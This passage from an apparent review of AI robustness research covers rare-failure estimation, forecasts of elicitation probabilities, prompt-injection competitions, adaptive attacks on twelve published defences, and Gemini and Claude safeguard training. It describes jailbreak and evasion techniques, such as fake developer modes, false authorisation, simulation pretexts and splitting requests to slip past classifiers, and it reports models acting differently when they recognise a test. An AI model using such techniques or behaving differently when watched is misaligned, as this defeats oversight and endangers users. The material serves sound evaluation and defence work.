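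On Wu and Hilton's benchmark with α = 1.5, GA-AMLS beat every earlier method on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied with QLD on the two-layer model. Importance sampling had been the best method at every model size under the old procedure but was no longer the best at any, and its estimates for the rarest tokens often fell to zero. With α = 2, which penalizes overestimates less, QLD beat GA-AMLS because QLD tends to overestimate.

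QLD's tendency to overestimate comes from its faulty assumption, and nothing guarantees that it would overestimate on a different model. This limits the relevance of the second ranking to high-stakes uses, even though an underestimate could lead a developer to release a dangerous model. A developer who wants a safety margin can multiply a more accurate estimate by ten. That would not fully protect users of GA-AMLS, because its errors varied more from token to token than QLD's and included some severe underestimates, especially on hexadecimal strings. Parulekar and Liu attribute these underestimates to a poor fit between their assumed distribution and the real activations.

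Some of the activations GA-AMLS counts may correspond to no possible input, a problem it shares with latent adversarial training. The benchmark is also imprecise at the lowest probabilities. A token with a probability of one in a billion should appear only about four times in 4.3 billion inputs, so the "true" value has a standard error of roughly 48%.

### Forecasting the worst query from a small test

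Chatbots choose their answers partly at random, so the same query can produce a refusal a thousand times and then a harmful answer. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use this randomness to get more information from a test in which nothing goes wrong. They define a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a random answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. Two queries that both produced harmless answers may have elicitation probabilities of one in a thousand and one in a billion, and the first is high enough to be a concern.

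Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, forecast how high the largest elicitation probabilities will be in a much bigger set of queries. Let Q(n) be the value that only one query in n exceeds. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

and assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls along a straight line:

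ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, shows that many distributions have an upper tail of this form, called a Gumbel tail. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to larger n.

An extrapolation from 1,000 test queries to a million shows what this involves. Suppose the test gives Q(100) = 10⁻⁶ and Q(1,000) = 10⁻⁴. (Two points are enough to draw the line, though a real forecast would use ten.) A straight line in ψ means that each tenfold increase in n divides the exponent by the same number, here 6/4 = 1.5:

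| One query in | Exponent | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (measured) | −4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | −2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | −1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | −1.19 | 6.5% |

The worst query in a million should therefore produce the bad behaviour about 6.5% of the time, even though the worst query in the test did so only about once in 10,000 answers. If users send each of the million queries once, the many moderately risky queries also add to the expected number of failures. Adding up the whole curve gives about 1.3 expected failures, so the chance of at least one is roughly 70%. A test with one answer per query would almost certainly have shown no failures.

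The forecast is very sensitive to the measurements. If Q(1,000) were about three times higher, at 10⁻³·⁵, the forecast for the worst query would rise from 6.5% to 20%. If it were about three times lower, the forecast would fall to 1.3%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the Gumbel method on requests for help with 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and they used between 100 and 1,000 of these to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted one curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated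 the probability 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method.

To save computation, most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which can be calculated without generating any answers. A smaller experiment sampled real answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude, but it covered 10,000 queries per substance and excluded substances for which a small test had already found a query that worked more than half the time.

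The researchers also forecast whether a model would choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions under different system prompts, which are a developer's standing instructions to the model. When no prompt in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not, forecasts of that answer's highest probability were off by an average of 14 percentage points. These answers may not reflect what a model would do when it can act freely.

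None of these tests extrapolated more than three orders of magnitude beyond the sample. Extrapolating from 1,000 queries to a million also spans three orders of magnitude, but it ends at a larger scale than any in the experiments. Forecasting for billions of queries a day would extend the same line several orders of magnitude further, with no way to check whether it still holds.

### Estimating the risk of a single query

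The weak point in this forecasting method is the cost of measuring elicitation probabilities from real answers. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce it by applying importance sampling to answers instead of inputs. For one fixed query, they sample answers from an unsafe version of the model and reweight each by

(its probability under the original model) / (its probability under the unsafe version)

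If an answer is 10,000 times as likely under the unsafe version as under the original model, it counts for one ten-thousandth of an answer in the estimate. To make the unsafe version, they steer the original model's activations away from refusal. Steering too strongly would produce answers that the original would essentially never give, so they also blend the two models' predictions and switch to the original after the first part of an answer. They use some of the queries to choose the combination of these settings that should give the steadiest estimates.

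Angell and colleagues first showed that such estimates are needed. They gave five openly available models 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose its most likely next token. When the researchers sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests. The corresponding figures for Olmo 3, the safest of the five, were 0.3% and 17.9%.

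Their method matched the results of this brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples. However, the comparison excluded any query for which 10,000 ordinary samples had produced no harmful answer, so the method's estimates of one in a million or lower remain unchecked. Even ten harmful answers in 10,000 samples give a 95% confidence interval of about 0.05% to 0.18%.

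A judge model decided which answers were harmful, and its errors limit how low an estimate can usefully go. If a judge marks one in 1,000 harmless answers as harmful, the estimate can hardly fall below 0.1%, however rare real harm becomes. Sampling more answers also won't reveal a kind of harm that the judge always misses.

The methods also differ in what they treat as random. Wu and Hilton vary the input and have the model always give its top prediction, while Angell and colleagues fix the input and vary the answer. Jones and colleagues need to account for both, and better estimates for single queries would make their forecasts more reliable. Angell and colleagues tried combining their estimates with this kind of forecasting on 7,725 rewordings of their harmful requests, using 30% to predict the worst risk among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the random split could put rewordings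 of the same request in both groups, making this an easy test of how well the predictions would carry over to new requests.

Other researchers have recently looked for ways to steer the sampling with less computation. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, use random walks through complete answers. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, sample only from the original model and repeatedly shift effort towards unfinished answers whose internal activations suggest that they will become harmful. Any such guide has the same problem that Uesato and colleagues met with the humanoid. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that a perfect guide's score before the first word would already be the probability that the tester wants to estimate.

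### When the inputs change

Every figure in this section holds for a stated distribution of inputs. Wu and Hilton's probabilities apply to their eight kinds of random text, and Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same source. If the inputs change, the failure rate can change too. If no input becomes more than k times as common as it was in the test, the new failure rate is at most k times the old one, because each failing input contributes at most k times as much as before. A model that fails once in a million uses would fail at most once in 1,000 after a shift with k = 1,000.

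An adversary has no reason to stay within such a limit. Someone who sends only the risky inputs from the first importance-sampling example will see the model fail 10% of the time, 100,000 times the estimated rate, even though the estimate was correct.

Even rewording that isn't meant to be adversarial can change the estimate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each harmful request in 25 ways, without trying to make the wording more effective. For one request, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Microsoft's Phi-4 model rose from about one in a million with the original wording to 19% with the worst rewording. An estimate for one wording is therefore a poor predictor of how the model will respond when a different user asks for the same thing.

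Wu and Hilton's proposal to test on a very wide distribution would in principle cover such changes, because every possible input would have some probability. But the wider the distribution, the smaller the probabilities the estimator has to measure. A random number of the right length has about one chance in 10³⁰⁸ of being a factor of RSA-2048, whereas the benchmark only goes down to one in 10⁹. An estimator would have to distinguish 10⁻³⁰⁸ from zero to detect a model that fails only when given those factors.

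## Tests under distribution shift and against adaptive attackers

Inputs can change in several ways after a developer has trained and tested a model, and reports of robustness often describe them all with a single phrase, such as "generalises to unseen attacks". A model can perform well under one kind of change and badly under another, so readers need to know which kind a test covered.

### Four kinds of shift

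| What changes | A test that covers it |
|---|---|
| The attacks, on a familiar task | Whole families of attack that the developer kept out of training |
| The tasks, tools or topics | Whole environments or topics that the developer kept out of training |
| The adversary | New attackers who can study and query the finished system |
| The move from testing to real use | Traffic from the deployed system, collected after training ended |

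Howe and colleagues tested the first kind of shift by moving the attack text from the end of the input to the beginning, and the protection became unreliable. Testing on a random tenth of the attacks held out from training would not have revealed this, because those attacks would resemble the ones the model was trained on.

A model can be vulnerable on new topics even to familiar attacks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies describes a model that his team at the UK AI Security Institute needed about five hours to jailbreak on biological misuse, but only about ten minutes on other harmful topics. He attributes the difference to the developer's effort to defend against a narrow set of biological requests. A test on biology alone would have greatly overstated the model's overall robustness.

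Testing a model against a stronger adversary requires attackers who start work after the developer has finished the model and who change their approach when an attack fails, so a fixed set of attacks is not enough.

Deployment can combine all of these changes and add others. A model may behave differently if it recognises a test. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a search of more than 2,700 transcripts from the institute's own tests that found a few cases where models noticed the test and acted differently. The deployed system may also differ from the tested one. The Decoder reports that after the institute broke the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem kept the institute from checking how effective the final version was.

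### A competition among 464 attackers

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in an email, web page, code file or other material that an agent reads while working for a user. The competition's 41 scenarios covered agents that used tools, wrote software or operated a computer through its screen. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and its final reply gave the user no sign of it.

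The participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded, including at least one against every model. The success rate was 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. In the main rounds, participants found at least one successful attack on Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios and on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13.

Across all models, attacks succeeded on 4.8% of attempts against agents using tools, 3.1% against agents operating a computer and 2.5% against coding agents. But Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost twice as vulnerable when operating a computer (16.2%) as when using tools (8.9%). Dziemian and colleagues built the coding scenarios from real transcripts, and they suggest that the success rate against coding agents may have been lower because these scenarios looked more like the models' safety-training data.

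More capable models were not reliably more robust. The correlation between a model's score on a hard science test and its attack success rate was weak and could easily have arisen by chance. The UK AI Security Institute found a similarly weak relationship in an earlier competition and concluded that robustness depends mostly on how much effort developers put into defences.

Dziemian and colleagues then reran a sample of 2,679 successful attacks on every model. Attacks that had worked on a robust model usually worked on weaker ones too. The 44 that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 worked 44% to 81% of the time on the other models, depending on the model. None of the attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5. Redwood's filters had shown the same pattern, which suggests that a well-defended model shares most of its remaining weaknesses with other models.

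The rerun also included Gemini 3 Pro, which had not been in the competition. Only 16% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 45% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 3 Pro may well be more robust, but the comparison favours it because participants had written some of the attacks specifically for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Unlike most real attackers, participants could see the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to provoke. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their attack success rates as an upper bound on agents' vulnerability to single-turn attacks. The bound holds only for attackers no more skilled than the participants. Many participants may have been beginners, and an expert's success rate could be much higher than the average.

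### How leakage flatters a result

The competition also shows how easily training attacks can leak into a test. The researchers found 63 almost identical successful attacks, all based on the pretense that the agent was inside a simulation. With small changes, this template worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and against nine models.

If a developer shuffles all the successful attacks, trains on 80% of them and tests on the rest, copies of the template will end up in both sets. Splitting by scenario won't prevent this, because the template works in so many scenarios. The developer has to group similar attacks first and keep each group entirely in one set. Splitting by participant would also be sensible, since four of the five groups of similar attacks the researchers identified each came from a single participant.

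The effect on the result can be large. If 60% of the test attacks are near-copies of training attacks and succeed 1% of the time, while the other 40% are new and succeed 50% of the time, the test gives an attack success rate of

0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 50% = 20.6%

The developer would report that about one attack in five works, when half of all new attacks do.

### What each measure counts

An attack success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Participants in the competition could try an attack, look at the agent's response, and submit the attack for judging only if the response seemed promising. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of all attempts but 12.8% of the 67,634 attacks submitted for judging.

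The number of attempts matters too. With an independent 4% chance each time, the chance of at least one success in 50 attempts is

1 − 0.96⁵⁰ ≈ 87%

Repeating an attack even a few times can make it more likely to succeed. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Chatbots Highly Vulnerable to Jailbreaks, UK Researchers Find* describes an early test by the UK institute in which four models gave harmful answers in 90% to 100% of cases when researchers ran the same attacks five times. If the attempts were independent, a 37% chance of success on each would be enough to reach 90%.

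Real attempts are not independent, so the true figure can be well above or below the formula's estimate. It is lower when failures are concentrated in certain tasks. Suppose attacks succeed 8% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. The average is still 4%, but an attacker with 50 attempts at each task will succeed on only about 49% of the tasks.

Something like this happened with Claude Opus 4.5. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against it, an average of roughly 324 per scenario. If every attempt had the same 0.5% chance of succeeding, about 30 of the 37 scenarios would have had at least one success, but only 13 did. Participants did not spread their attempts evenly, which may explain part of the gap, but some scenarios were probably much harder to break than others.

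The formula underestimates the success rate when attackers learn from their failures. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) found in *GPT-Red* that, with the same number of queries to a model, an attacker that refined its attack after each response succeeded more often than one that made separate attempts, especially when the number of queries was large. The only reliable way to measure the success rate within 50 attempts is to let attackers make 50 attempts.

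Time to first success accounts for learning because it covers the whole search. But some searches never succeed, and if testers leave those out, the average covers only the easier targets.

None of these measures reflects how severe a failure is. A defence could halve the number of successful attacks but leave the most harmful one working, which would be a poor result where a single failure is unacceptable. Testers therefore need to examine the most severe failure separately, including whether the model's harmful answer was accurate and useful. The UK AI Security Institute warns that a model's compliance with a harmful request may not indicate risk, since the information could be wrong or of no use to a novice.

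Testers should also report over-refusal beside every one of these figures.

### Twelve published defences

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested what happens when the attacker starts after the defender has finished. The researchers, several of whom worked at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, chose 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections:

- Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO change the instructions that the model receives.
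- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model on examples of attacks.
- Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters that look for attacks in text.
- Data Sentinel and MELON rely on a hidden check that the attacker is assumed not to know about.

The originally reported attack success rates were near zero for most of these defences. Those tests usually used a fixed set of old attacks, or an automatic attack not adapted to the defence.

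Nasr and colleagues used four classes of attacker. The first followed gradients. The second was a language model trained by reinforcement learning and given the methods section of each defence's paper. The third was a search program that had a language model repeatedly rewrite the most promising attacks using feedback from the target. The fourth was a group of more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the researchers ran only the attackers they expected to work.

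The table shows results from AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks for testing prompt injections. The fixed attack is a standard template that comes with AgentDojo. The search program could make up to 800 queries per scenario, and the median covers only the scenarios where it succeeded.

| System | Fixed attack succeeded | Search attack succeeded | Median queries to success | User tasks completed |
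|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no defence | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% |
| with Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% |
| with Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% |
| with PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% |
| with Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% |
| with Protect AI | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% |
| with MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% |
| with PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% |
| GPT-5 Mini, no defence | 0% | 75% | 58 | 72% |
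| Llama 3.3, no defence | 35% | 100% | 14 | 57% |
| MetaSecAlign | 5% | 96% | 37 | 73% |

A model that resists every old attack can still be vulnerable to new ones, as the row for GPT-5 Mini shows. The fixed attack never worked on this model, which had no added defence, but the search program succeeded in three-quarters of the scenarios.

On other benchmarks, the trained attacker succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and in every test against Circuit Breakers and StruQ. It also got past Data Sentinel every time, although Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks.

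MetaSecAlign is the most informative case for judging adversarial training because it is a version of Llama 3.3 trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported that 2% of AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded. The training helped against the fixed attack, but the search attack still worked in 96% of scenarios. The median number of queries rose about 2.6-fold, from 14 to 37. Redwood's training had likewise roughly doubled the time contractors needed to find failures, but failures were still not hard to find in either case.

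Nasr and colleagues point to image classifiers, where training against a fixed or weak set of attacks did not protect against new ones. They write that the only adversarial training known to have produced real robustness generates attacks against the current model inside the training loop, and that it protected only against the kinds of attack it used. This favors repeatedly generating attacks and training on them over training once on a collection of attacks. But generating attacks during training isn't enough. Data Sentinel's detector was trained with a minimax objective, which pits it against an adversary, and it still failed.

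Knowing how a defence works helps an attacker. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent still takes the same actions, MELON attributes them to an injected instruction. Against Llama 3.3, the search program succeeded 76% of the time without information about how MELON works and 95% of the time with it. When it had this information, the program wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising.

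People as a group did better than the search program. In each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded in 69% of them. This compares many people with one run of the program. Of the three people who attempted all 29, the best succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the program.

The human competition also shows why a success rate per attempt can mislead. With MELON added to a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the share of successful submissions fell from 11.1% to 0.4%, yet participants still beat every challenge. With PromptGuard added to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the share rose from 9.3% to 23.8%. A filter that can only block text is unlikely to help an attacker, so the rise was probably due to differences in who tried each challenge and what they had already learned.

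Nasr and colleagues assumed attackers with large computing resources and detailed knowledge because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. A defender could fairly object that most real attackers lack these advantages. However, where the search program succeeded, it needed a median of only 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defence. Nasr and colleagues also accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated attackers, though the table shows that some filters greatly reduced the number of tasks completed.

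### Defences that limit what an attack can do

Nasr and colleagues left out "plan-then-execute" defences such as CaMeL because their attacks were bound to fail against these in most of the chosen scenarios. In such a system, the agent plans its sequence of actions from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside material, so an instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the plan.

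This protection comes from the system's design and does not depend on the model recognising an attack, so it covers attacks that nobody has thought of, which a search for failures cannot do. However, many useful tasks don't fit this design. An agent asked to read a message and do whatever it requires cannot plan its actions before reading. Nasr and colleagues warn that such systems suit a limited set of tasks and noticeably reduce usefulness. Even with a fixed plan, false information in the material could still lead the agent to give its user a wrong answer.

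Dziemian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from the attacks that worked across many models. They recommend designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions. Participants in their competition broke every model, including Meta's SecAlign model.

### Variation without an attacker

An agent can also become unreliable when nobody is attacking it. A developer can test for this by running the same task repeatedly, and by changing one thing at a time, such as rewording the request, renaming a tool, or making a tool return an error. Repeated runs matter because an average hides inconsistency. If the runs are independent, an agent that completes a task correctly 90% of the time will succeed ten times in a row only about 35% of the time.

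Nasr and colleagues report figures that provide a test of this kind, although they did not design it as one. Spotlighting only marks the trusted text in the input and tells the model to pay attention to it. This made almost no difference to how many user tasks Gemini 2.5 Pro completed, but it lowered Llama 3.3's completion rate from 57% to 39%. Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request, lowered Llama's rate only to 54%, a difference small enough to be chance. A format change that is harmless for one model can therefore disrupt another, and a developer who tests only one format would not find out.

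In most of these failures, the agent merely didn't finish its task. To learn about high-stakes reliability, testers would have to count the runs in which an agent did something forbidden, as Angell and colleagues counted harmful answers to reworded requests.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across a range of harmful requests. It found one for every system it tested. It also compared two leading models, released six months apart, on biological misuse. Finding a universal jailbreak took ten minutes for the first model, because a publicly known attack worked, and more than seven hours for the second, which required a new attack.

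Progress elsewhere has been uneven. Davies says that recent models from different companies took his team from about 30 minutes to about five hours to break. For GPT-5.5, The Decoder reports that it took six hours to find an attack that worked on every malicious cybersecurity request tested.

Davies calls attack time a "pretty rough metric". His team gains experience, so it may find more in seven hours of work than it did in seven hours the year before. The metric also leaves out most of the work done by computers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the team using a program to send thousands of automated prompts to a system that had refused a request, until it complied. An expert with better software could therefore break the same model in less time.

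FAR.AI found much weaker protection in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an openly available Chinese model. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, first sent it plain harmful requests about weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism, and it refused them all. Then they tried three kinds of attack:

| Attack | Attacker's time | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A public jailbreak that pretends to switch on a developer test mode | 15 minutes | 100% |
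| A false claim that the user has special authorisation | 45 minutes | 99.6% |
| Text placed at the start of the model's answer, as if it had already judged the request safe | 150 minutes | 99.6% |

The model kept nearly all of its ability in biology, chemistry and coding while jailbroken, so these were serious failures. The first attack had circulated on social media as a jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model, and it worked unchanged. A test using publicly known attacks could have caught it before release, so it involved no distribution shift.

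FAR.AI later measured attacks by cost instead of time. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it built a program that combines known jailbreaking techniques and estimated what an attacker would spend using it to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three-quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. The cost was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

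FAR.AI cautions that its results do not certify either model as secure, and there is evidence that a different adversary could do better against GPT-5.6. According to a summary of OpenAI's system card by the vendor Penligent, the UK institute found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity requests in every round of testing up to the model's launch, some of them within hours. OpenAI had also used over 700,000 GPU hours to search for universal jailbreaks automatically. The institute had much more access than an ordinary user, and OpenAI may have fixed those attacks before FAR.AI's test. Even so, FAR.AI's failure to find a universal jailbreak gives little assurance against experts who invent new techniques.

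### What a longer search implies about the failures that remain

If all failures were equally hard to find, the increase in search time from ten minutes to seven hours would mean that the second model had only one failure for every 42 in the first.

But the same times could arise with almost no reduction in the number of failures. A model might have 101 failures, one of which is publicly known. Testers need ten minutes on average to find that one and 700 hours to find any particular one of the other 100, so they will usually break the model in about ten minutes. If the developer fixes the public failure, testers need an average of seven hours to find one of the remaining 100. The search then takes 42 times as long, though the number of failures has fallen by only 1%.

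The institute's comparison could fit either account. The first time it gives is how long an expert took to apply a known attack, and the second is how long it took to invent a new one. Testers would learn more if they kept looking for failures after the first successful attack. If a model has few failures, new ones should become harder to find as testers discover more of them.

In the competition run by Dziemian and colleagues, the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in line with the number of attempts, with no sign of levelling off. But the researchers removed only exact duplicates, so a participant who kept rewording one trick would have produced the same steady growth. To estimate how many weaknesses remain, testers would need to count distinct weaknesses instead of successful texts.

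Two independent teams could make a rough estimate by comparing what they find, much as ecologists estimate a fish population by seeing how many tagged fish turn up in a second catch. If the teams find n₁ and n₂ distinct weaknesses and m of them are the same, the estimated total is

n₁ × n₂ / m

If two teams each find 20 weaknesses and 10 of them are the same, the estimated total is 40. If only one is the same, the estimate is 400. This assumes that every weakness is equally easy to find and that the teams search independently. Teams that know the same techniques will tend to find the same weaknesses, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate also leaves out any weakness that neither team could have found.

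An attack that needs a longer search takes more effort, which may deter some people. But once an attack is published, others can use it easily, as FAR.AI did with the DeepSeek jailbreak. A company that runs its own model can then block the attack, but people who have downloaded an openly available model can keep using their unpatched copies.

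## Developers' reports on training production systems

Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI have published accounts of how they use attacks to train systems that the public relies on. Each tested its own system, so each chose the attackers, the tasks and the definition of success. But developers can run tests that outsiders cannot, because they can attack a model during training, query it as often as they like, and try a new filter on real traffic before letting it block anyone.

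### Automated attacks on Gemini

At Google DeepMind, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether indirect prompt injection could make Google's Gemini models hand over private information, in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*. In one scenario, a user asks Gemini to summarise an email that contains an attacker's instructions, known as the trigger. The attack succeeds only if Gemini calls the email function to send the attacker the right information, such as the user's passport number. A program can check this, so the test needs no judge model.

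The attacker does not know the passport number or what the user and Gemini have already discussed, so a good trigger must work in many conversations. In symbols, the attacker looks for the trigger x that maximises

the average, over private data d and user requests u, of S(x, d, u)

where S is 1 if Gemini sends the data to the attacker and 0 if it does not. Nobody can compute this average for real users, so Shi and colleagues generated 2,000 artificial conversations for each scenario. They developed triggers on some of these and measured success on others.

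They used four automatic attacks:

- Actor-Critic has one language model propose triggers and another suggest improvements, guided by the probability that Gemini will make the function call the attacker wants.
- Beam Search starts with a plain request for the information, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that raise this probability.
- TAP sees only Gemini's output. Because an attack either works or fails, TAP measures progress by how many edits would turn Gemini's response into the desired function call.
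- Linear Generation shows a language model some successful triggers and asks it to adapt them to new situations. It can produce thousands, and Google DeepMind used it mainly to create training data.

Gemini 2.0 had little resistance to attack without added defences. In every scenario, at least one of the first three attacks found a trigger that worked in over 70% of the test conversations. Creating a highly successful trigger cost less than $10.

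### Training Gemini 2.5 and attacking it again

Google DeepMind then trained Gemini 2.5 on successful triggers paired with good responses. To get these responses, the researchers added a warning to the end of the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information, and kept those in which the model did what the user had asked and ignored the attacker. They also used reinforcement learning, which needs no example responses. The training data included attacks through the email functions but not the calendar functions.

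Shi and colleagues ran the attacks afresh against the trained model. The table shows how often the best trigger obtained a passport number.

| Attack | Email: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar: Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor-Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction in attack success of about 47%, measured in percentage points (from 89% to 42%). But a real attacker would use whichever method worked best, and TAP still succeeded in nearly every calendar conversation. TAP also needed only half as many queries to develop its best calendar trigger as it had against Gemini 2.0.

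Shi and colleagues tested both Gemini 2.0 and Gemini 2.5 on 1,799 prompts containing triggers developed against Gemini 2.0, for five tools that were not in the training data. These attacks succeeded 92% of the time against Gemini 2.0 and 18% against Gemini 2.5. The researchers write that without the adapted attacks, they would have wrongly concluded that Gemini 2.5 was more robust than it is.

Gemini's developers suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability explains some of the disappointing results against attacks in ordinary language. A model that follows instructions better may also be more likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

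Adapting an attack to a defence does not always make it stronger. Shi and colleagues also tested eight added defences on Gemini 2.0. The adapted attack did at least as well as the original in 16 of 24 comparisons and worse in the other eight. The researchers think some defences mislead the attacker's search without removing the weakness. A developer who tried only adapted attacks could therefore overestimate how well such a defence works, so running both kinds is worthwhile.

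When the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 the warning during use as well, TAP's success rate in the calendar scenario fell from 94.6% to 6.2%. The same warning had lowered the rate to 10.8% on Gemini 2.0, so in this scenario a sentence in the prompt protected the model far more than adversarial training did. But the warning also discourages Gemini from sharing private information when the user wants it to, such as when booking travel.

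The evidence that adversarial training did not make Gemini 2.5 less useful is fairly general. The model scored about as well as other leading models on a public leaderboard, which does not measure how often a model mistakes a legitimate instruction for an attack.

### How Anthropic trains its filters

Anthropic focused on filters around its Claude models, much as Redwood had filtered a story generator. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks that would help a novice with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They concentrated on universal jailbreaks because a novice would need detailed answers to many questions and could not tell which answers were wrong.

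The researchers began with a "constitution", a plain-language list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model without safety training wrote requests in each category, along with harmful and harmless answers. The researchers then paraphrased and translated this material or wrapped it in known jailbreaks. They also gave a model descriptions of jailbreaking techniques and asked it to invent new attacks. Harmless requests collected from contractors helped limit false alarms.

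Anthropic used these examples to train two classifiers. One reads the user's input, and the other scores Claude's answer while Claude is writing it and can stop it partway through.

The automatic attacker in this process follows instructions and does not learn from its successes, unlike the attacker models in self-play. People made the sustained attempts to beat the filter. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that could get the model to answer ten forbidden questions. The researchers estimate from usage logs that participants spent about 4,700 hours, with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. No submitted jailbreak got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. When the researchers required detail similar to the unprotected model's, nobody got more than six answers.

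The prototype refused many more requests than later versions did. An improved version increased refusals on Anthropic's real traffic by only 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation to run the model. In an automated test with new jailbreaks, the model refused over 95% with the classifiers, compared with 14% without them. People spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, but not the improved version, so the human test does not show how robust the improved version was.

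A software error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer, which made one report look at first like a universal jailbreak. Better training data would not have prevented this failure, and testing the classifier alone would not have revealed it.

### Attacks that required a new design

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed in the original filters. Attackers could scatter pieces of a request through harmless material, such as computer code, and have the model put them together. They could also get the model to replace dangerous terms with innocent ones, so that its answer looked harmless to a classifier that could not see the prompt.

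Such attacks make the model's answers worse. On a difficult science test, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. This loss of accuracy protects against some misuse, but the difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

The second weakness came partly from the classifier's design. An output classifier receives only the answer, so it cannot recognise a code whose key is in the prompt, however many examples it trains on. Anthropic therefore switched to an "exchange classifier", which receives both the prompt and the answer. The researchers did not need a new training method, because their existing input classifier already did this job well.

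An exchange classifier uses about 50% more computation than the original pair, so Anthropic next looked for savings. The final system first applies a linear probe, which calculates a score from the activations that Claude has already computed. For token t, the score is

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

where aₜ holds the activations and training chooses w and b. During training, the researchers average the score over 16 tokens, so that one odd word does not set off an alarm.

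Each label applied to a whole conversation, but a harmful answer may start harmlessly, so the developers weighted the error at each position in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ), where z̄ₜ is the averaged score. A low score during the harmless opening of a harmful answer therefore adds little to the total error, while a confident false alarm adds a lot.

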